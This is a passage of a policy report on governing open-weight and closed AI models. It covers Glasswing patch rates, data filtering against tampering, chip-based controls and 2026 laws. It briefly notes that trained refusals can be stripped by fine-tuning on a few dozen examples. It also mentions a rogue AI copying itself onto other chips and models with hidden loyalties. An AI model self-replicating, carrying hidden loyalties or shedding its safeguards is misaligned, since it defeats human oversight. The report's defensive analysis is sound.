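| Outside checks on closed developers | A check on power grabs, but little privacy or permanence | The same as for any closed service | Concentrated control |

### Does a head start give defenders enough time?

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that build or maintain essential software. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

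Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic and 33 partner organizations had together counted more than 135,000 flaws of every severity but only about 9,300 patches. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher because it surveyed a limited number of partners.

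| Flaws | Date in 2026 | Found or reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects | May 22 | 530 | 75 (14%) |
| Flaws found by 33 partners and Anthropic | October | Over 135,000 | Over 9,300 patches (about 7%) |
| All flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects | November 2 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | November 9 | 7,349 | 217 (3%) |
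| Flaws Mozilla found in Firefox 150 | By May 22 | 271 | 271 (100%) |

These percentages are hard to compare because one patch can fix several flaws, and the ledger is a separate list in which Anthropic records each flaw in coded form so that others can later check its claims. The count of 217 fixes comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had found a similar mismatch in September, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger carefully.

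How quickly flaws get fixed depends largely on who owns the code. Mozilla's engineers could repair Firefox themselves. Companies that used Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were working on their own software. By October, Google had patched the flaws behind 62 tracking numbers it had assigned to Chrome findings from an unreleased Claude model, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Open-source projects usually rely on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

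Some of the unfixed flaws are also less serious than they look. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, by Garrity's count. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that Anthropic asked the public to trust its figures without releasing the details.

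Helen Toner of CSET coined the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between when a dangerous ability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. She thought society should use that time to prepare, since it could not prevent the ability's spread indefinitely. For hacking at the level of Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted about five months, which was too short to complete most of the repairs. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people, possibly including attackers, were finding the same flaws.

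Anthropic plans to shorten the usual 90 days of secrecy for high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline pressures maintainers to act, but if they miss it, attackers learn the details sooner.

Z.ai chose a much shorter delay for GLM-5.3. It offered the model as a service on August 14 and held back the weights for about two weeks while security partners tested it. During that time it limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. That limit stopped being effective once anyone could download the model. Z.ai had published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash before the full model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports,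 and that model can also build working exploits.

Two weeks may be long enough to test a model, but Anthropic gives about the same figure as the average time to patch a single serious flaw. With the baseline rates, Commey's formula for a defender-first window puts the chance that a two-week window succeeds at only about 9%.

OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register for their strongest hacking models, and neither has set a date for opening them to everyone. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program with three levels of access. Security teams, open-source maintainers and established researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.1 for defensive work such as investigating a break-in. Only organizations can apply for permission to run authorized attacks on their own systems. A small group that tests power grids, flight systems and bank transfers has the fewest restrictions, and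 Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

Such a program could have helped Hugging Face investigate its July breach, while still letting the provider monitor users and withdraw access. But Anthropic and the US government decide who counts as a defender, and the government's June 2026 order ended access even for customers who had done nothing wrong. Vetted access reduces the danger from many attackers but does little to reduce the danger from a few powerful owners.

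The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to make delayed publication more dependable. American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust lawsuits when they cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the proposal would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. Competition among cloud companies would then keep prices low. The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models would be both strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Those models would trail the best closed systems, so they would help customers more than anyone resisting a sudden power grab.

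### Can developers publish a model without its dangerous skills?

If a model never learned how to grow a virus, an attacker gains much less by removing its refusals. Developers can try to prevent such learning by filtering documents about dangerous subjects out of the training data. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material related to biological threats. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but also removed many harmless documents.

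Filtering seems to last longer than other methods. An attacker can remove trained refusals in minutes with a few dozen examples, according to research cited by Gomes. Developers can also train a finished model to "unlearn" a subject, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reverses this. Hostile fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps. Even methods designed to resist tampering have held up for only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them, while filtered models have held up for thousands.

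Thousands of training steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker's main obstacle would then be finding the right training material, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how large that obstacle is. An attacker may not need to retrain the model at all. O'Brien's team found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answer. Filtering therefore hinders a beginner who depends on what the model remembers more than a trained person who already has the right papers.

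Filtering training data also works better for some subjects than for others. Removing a whole area of science has made models lastingly ignorant of it, but filtering has done less to stop offensive language or block very narrow topics. Hacking is harder to filter out because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps with the knowledge needed to write or repair one. When Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, the model's score on one hard hacking test fell by only about a tenth.

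AE Studio, a software company, and Anthropic have worked on modular training, which aims to confine dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that developers can remove. If it works, a developer could keep the complete model for approved virologists and publish a version without that part, without paying for two training runs. As with filtering, anyone with suitable data could still try to teach the published version the missing knowledge.

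Outsiders have little evidence that any published model would withstand tampering. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported the results of hostile fine-tuning before release. Their review lists 16 open technical problems, including how to test against many kinds of tampering at once, how to check the thousands of altered models that people share, and how to build a lasting identifying mark into a model's weights. Such a mark might help investigators work out which open model an attacker used and fill gaps in the very incomplete record of misuse.

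The review also considers split releases, in which users run part of a model on their own computers and the developer's servers run the rest. This keeps the developer involved but gives up much of the independence people want from open weights, because the model stops working if the servers do. Attackers can also reconstruct the missing part when it is small. A developer could instead publish encrypted weights that work only with specially prepared requests, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has roughly 100,000 times as many.

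Someone also has to build the safer models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the US government should make this a national priority, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But safer models would do little to stop an attacker who could download a more dangerous one from someone else.

### Could limits built into chips replace control over weights?

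Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks governments should regulate the machines that run AI and let the weights circulate. Weights are files that anyone can copy, like the encryption software that the United States failed to contain in the 1990s. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies design and make the most advanced ones.

He builds on the FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees) proposal. Each AI chip would have a tamper-proof enclosure and a small extra processor that checks whether the chip is following agreed rules. The processor could confirm, for example, that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing power, without revealing the model or the data.

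Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only in registered installations, to prevent secret copies. Chips would also report regularly to a licensing authority and lose some of their abilities if they didn't. Offline chips could instead use a license that expires unless renewed.

The rule against extra copies would help contain a rogue AI system, because the system could not copy itself onto another chip that enforced the rule. But it would also remove some of the freedom that open weights provide. A dissident can now run a downloaded model without asking anyone, but under this rule would need a registered machine to run one of the strongest models. Gomes says his rules don't restrict how people deploy models, which is hard to reconcile with tying the strongest ones to approved installations. People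 could still run smaller models as freely as they do today.

Older chips would not enforce the rules. Gomes argues that their share would fall as companies bought new ones, but the number left matters more to an attacker. Suppose there are 10 million older chips, the world's total doubles every year, and every new chip enforces the rules. After three years only one chip in eight would be unregulated, but up to 10 million would remain, and an attacker needs only a few dozen to run Kimi K3. American authorities have broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in less than a year. Gomes cites this as evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight, but smugglers could hide regulated chips too.

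The controls could also create the monopoly that open weights are supposed to prevent. If one government could remotely slow down or switch off other people's chips, it could target a rival company, an opposition party or a whole country. Gomes cites warnings that surveillance tools tend to be used beyond their original purpose, and that even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that someone else could turn off.

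He proposes dividing the authority. Several parties would have to sign any order to restrict chips, just as several people must agree before anyone can arm some nuclear weapons. Public records would list every order, the rules would expire unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups would have seats in the oversight body. If five of seven authorities had to sign, no government could act alone, but any three could block the response to a real emergency. The arrangement also depends on Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which dominate the design and production of advanced chips.

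Gomes models the international part on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. An AI equivalent would check the chips' records routinely and investigate unusual patterns or credible complaints. A country or company that broke the rules would first have to correct the problem. If it continued, it would lose its certification, and after serious violations the agency could ask member states to cut off the violator's access to chips. The IAEA also depends on states for enforcement.

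Countries accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Gomes wants to offer poorer countries a similar exchange, with funding for regulated chips and regional bodies to check them. This could bring AI to places that now have almost no suitable computers. But nuclear material is scarce and slow to produce, whereas an AI developer could train several new models while governments negotiated.

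### Who could check a closed developer?

Giving several independent institutions access to the best closed model would be a stronger check on a sudden power grab than open weights. Courts, legislators and allied governments could use the same system as the people they were watching, instead of an open model that lags behind it. But someone planning to seize power would try to cut off that access first.

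A law could require companies to give notice, reasons and a chance to appeal before they cut off a customer, and to keep older model versions running for a fixed time. That would protect a hospital from a sudden change of company policy, but not from an emergency government order unless the law also limited what the government could do.

Auditors could examine what the public can't see, such as who uses a model before its release, how much computing power each team gets, and whether a model has a hidden loyalty. Auditors have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings if the company they audit chooses and pays them, so auditors appointed by someone else would be more credible.

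Public computing centers could give universities, newspapers and small companies somewhere to run advanced models. A center run by a single government could become another means of control, so several cities, universities or countries would have to share its management. Users would still have less privacy than if they ran models on their own laptops.

Institutions could also share control of the weights. Suppose five courts, parliaments or allied states each kept a sealed copy of a leading model and could use it if the developer or its government abused its power. A would-be ruler would have to seize all five copies, which is harder if they are in different countries. But if each holder had a 2% chance a year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft a year would be about 10%. The copies would also need updating, and each holder would need its own chips to run the model.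 Sealed copies would still break the developer's monopoly, and far fewer people could misuse the model than if its weights were published.

### What do the laws say in late 2026?

Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no enforceable American framework governed open-weight models specifically. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models. Two days later, House members from both parties published a draft "Great American AI Act". FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would require large developers to report critical safety incidents and authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. It would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, which could remove one independent check on the companies and the federal government.

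After the Hugging Face breach, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill could help against a closed system that had escaped its developer's control. It would do little about weights already on private computers, and it would give one government more power over everyone who relies on American closed models.

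The United States treats Chinese open models mainly as a competitive and security risk. CAISI tests the strongest ones and publishes the results, and the Commerce Department limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. In early September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which is not yet law. The bill would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting American models would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, but an American model with the same hacking ability would help criminals just as much.

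*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, calls the bill a double standard and describes China's own approach as open and inclusive. China gains influence when the world uses its models. On August 22, open models handled a record 62% of the text passing through the American company Vercel's AI service, and Global Times credits Chinese models with most of the growth. Chinese law does not treat open models as a special danger. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike and, according to Özcan and colleagues, focus mainly on content, intellectual property and users' rights. Chinese companies are often more cautious than the official enthusiasm suggests, as Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's removal of cybersecurity data show.

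The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act frees open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, and the developer must then assess and reduce it. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took just over half that amount, although it slightly outscored Grok 4, which far exceeded the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can't easily monitor use afterwards.

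Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes a published model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing a model's refusals takes very little computing, so the most dangerous changes usually don't count as significant. A revised European directive on product liability partly fills this gap for products that companies put on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so a company that sells a defective AI system can be liable even if it wasn't careless. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and it doesn't reach a criminal who alters a model for private use, because he isn't selling a product.
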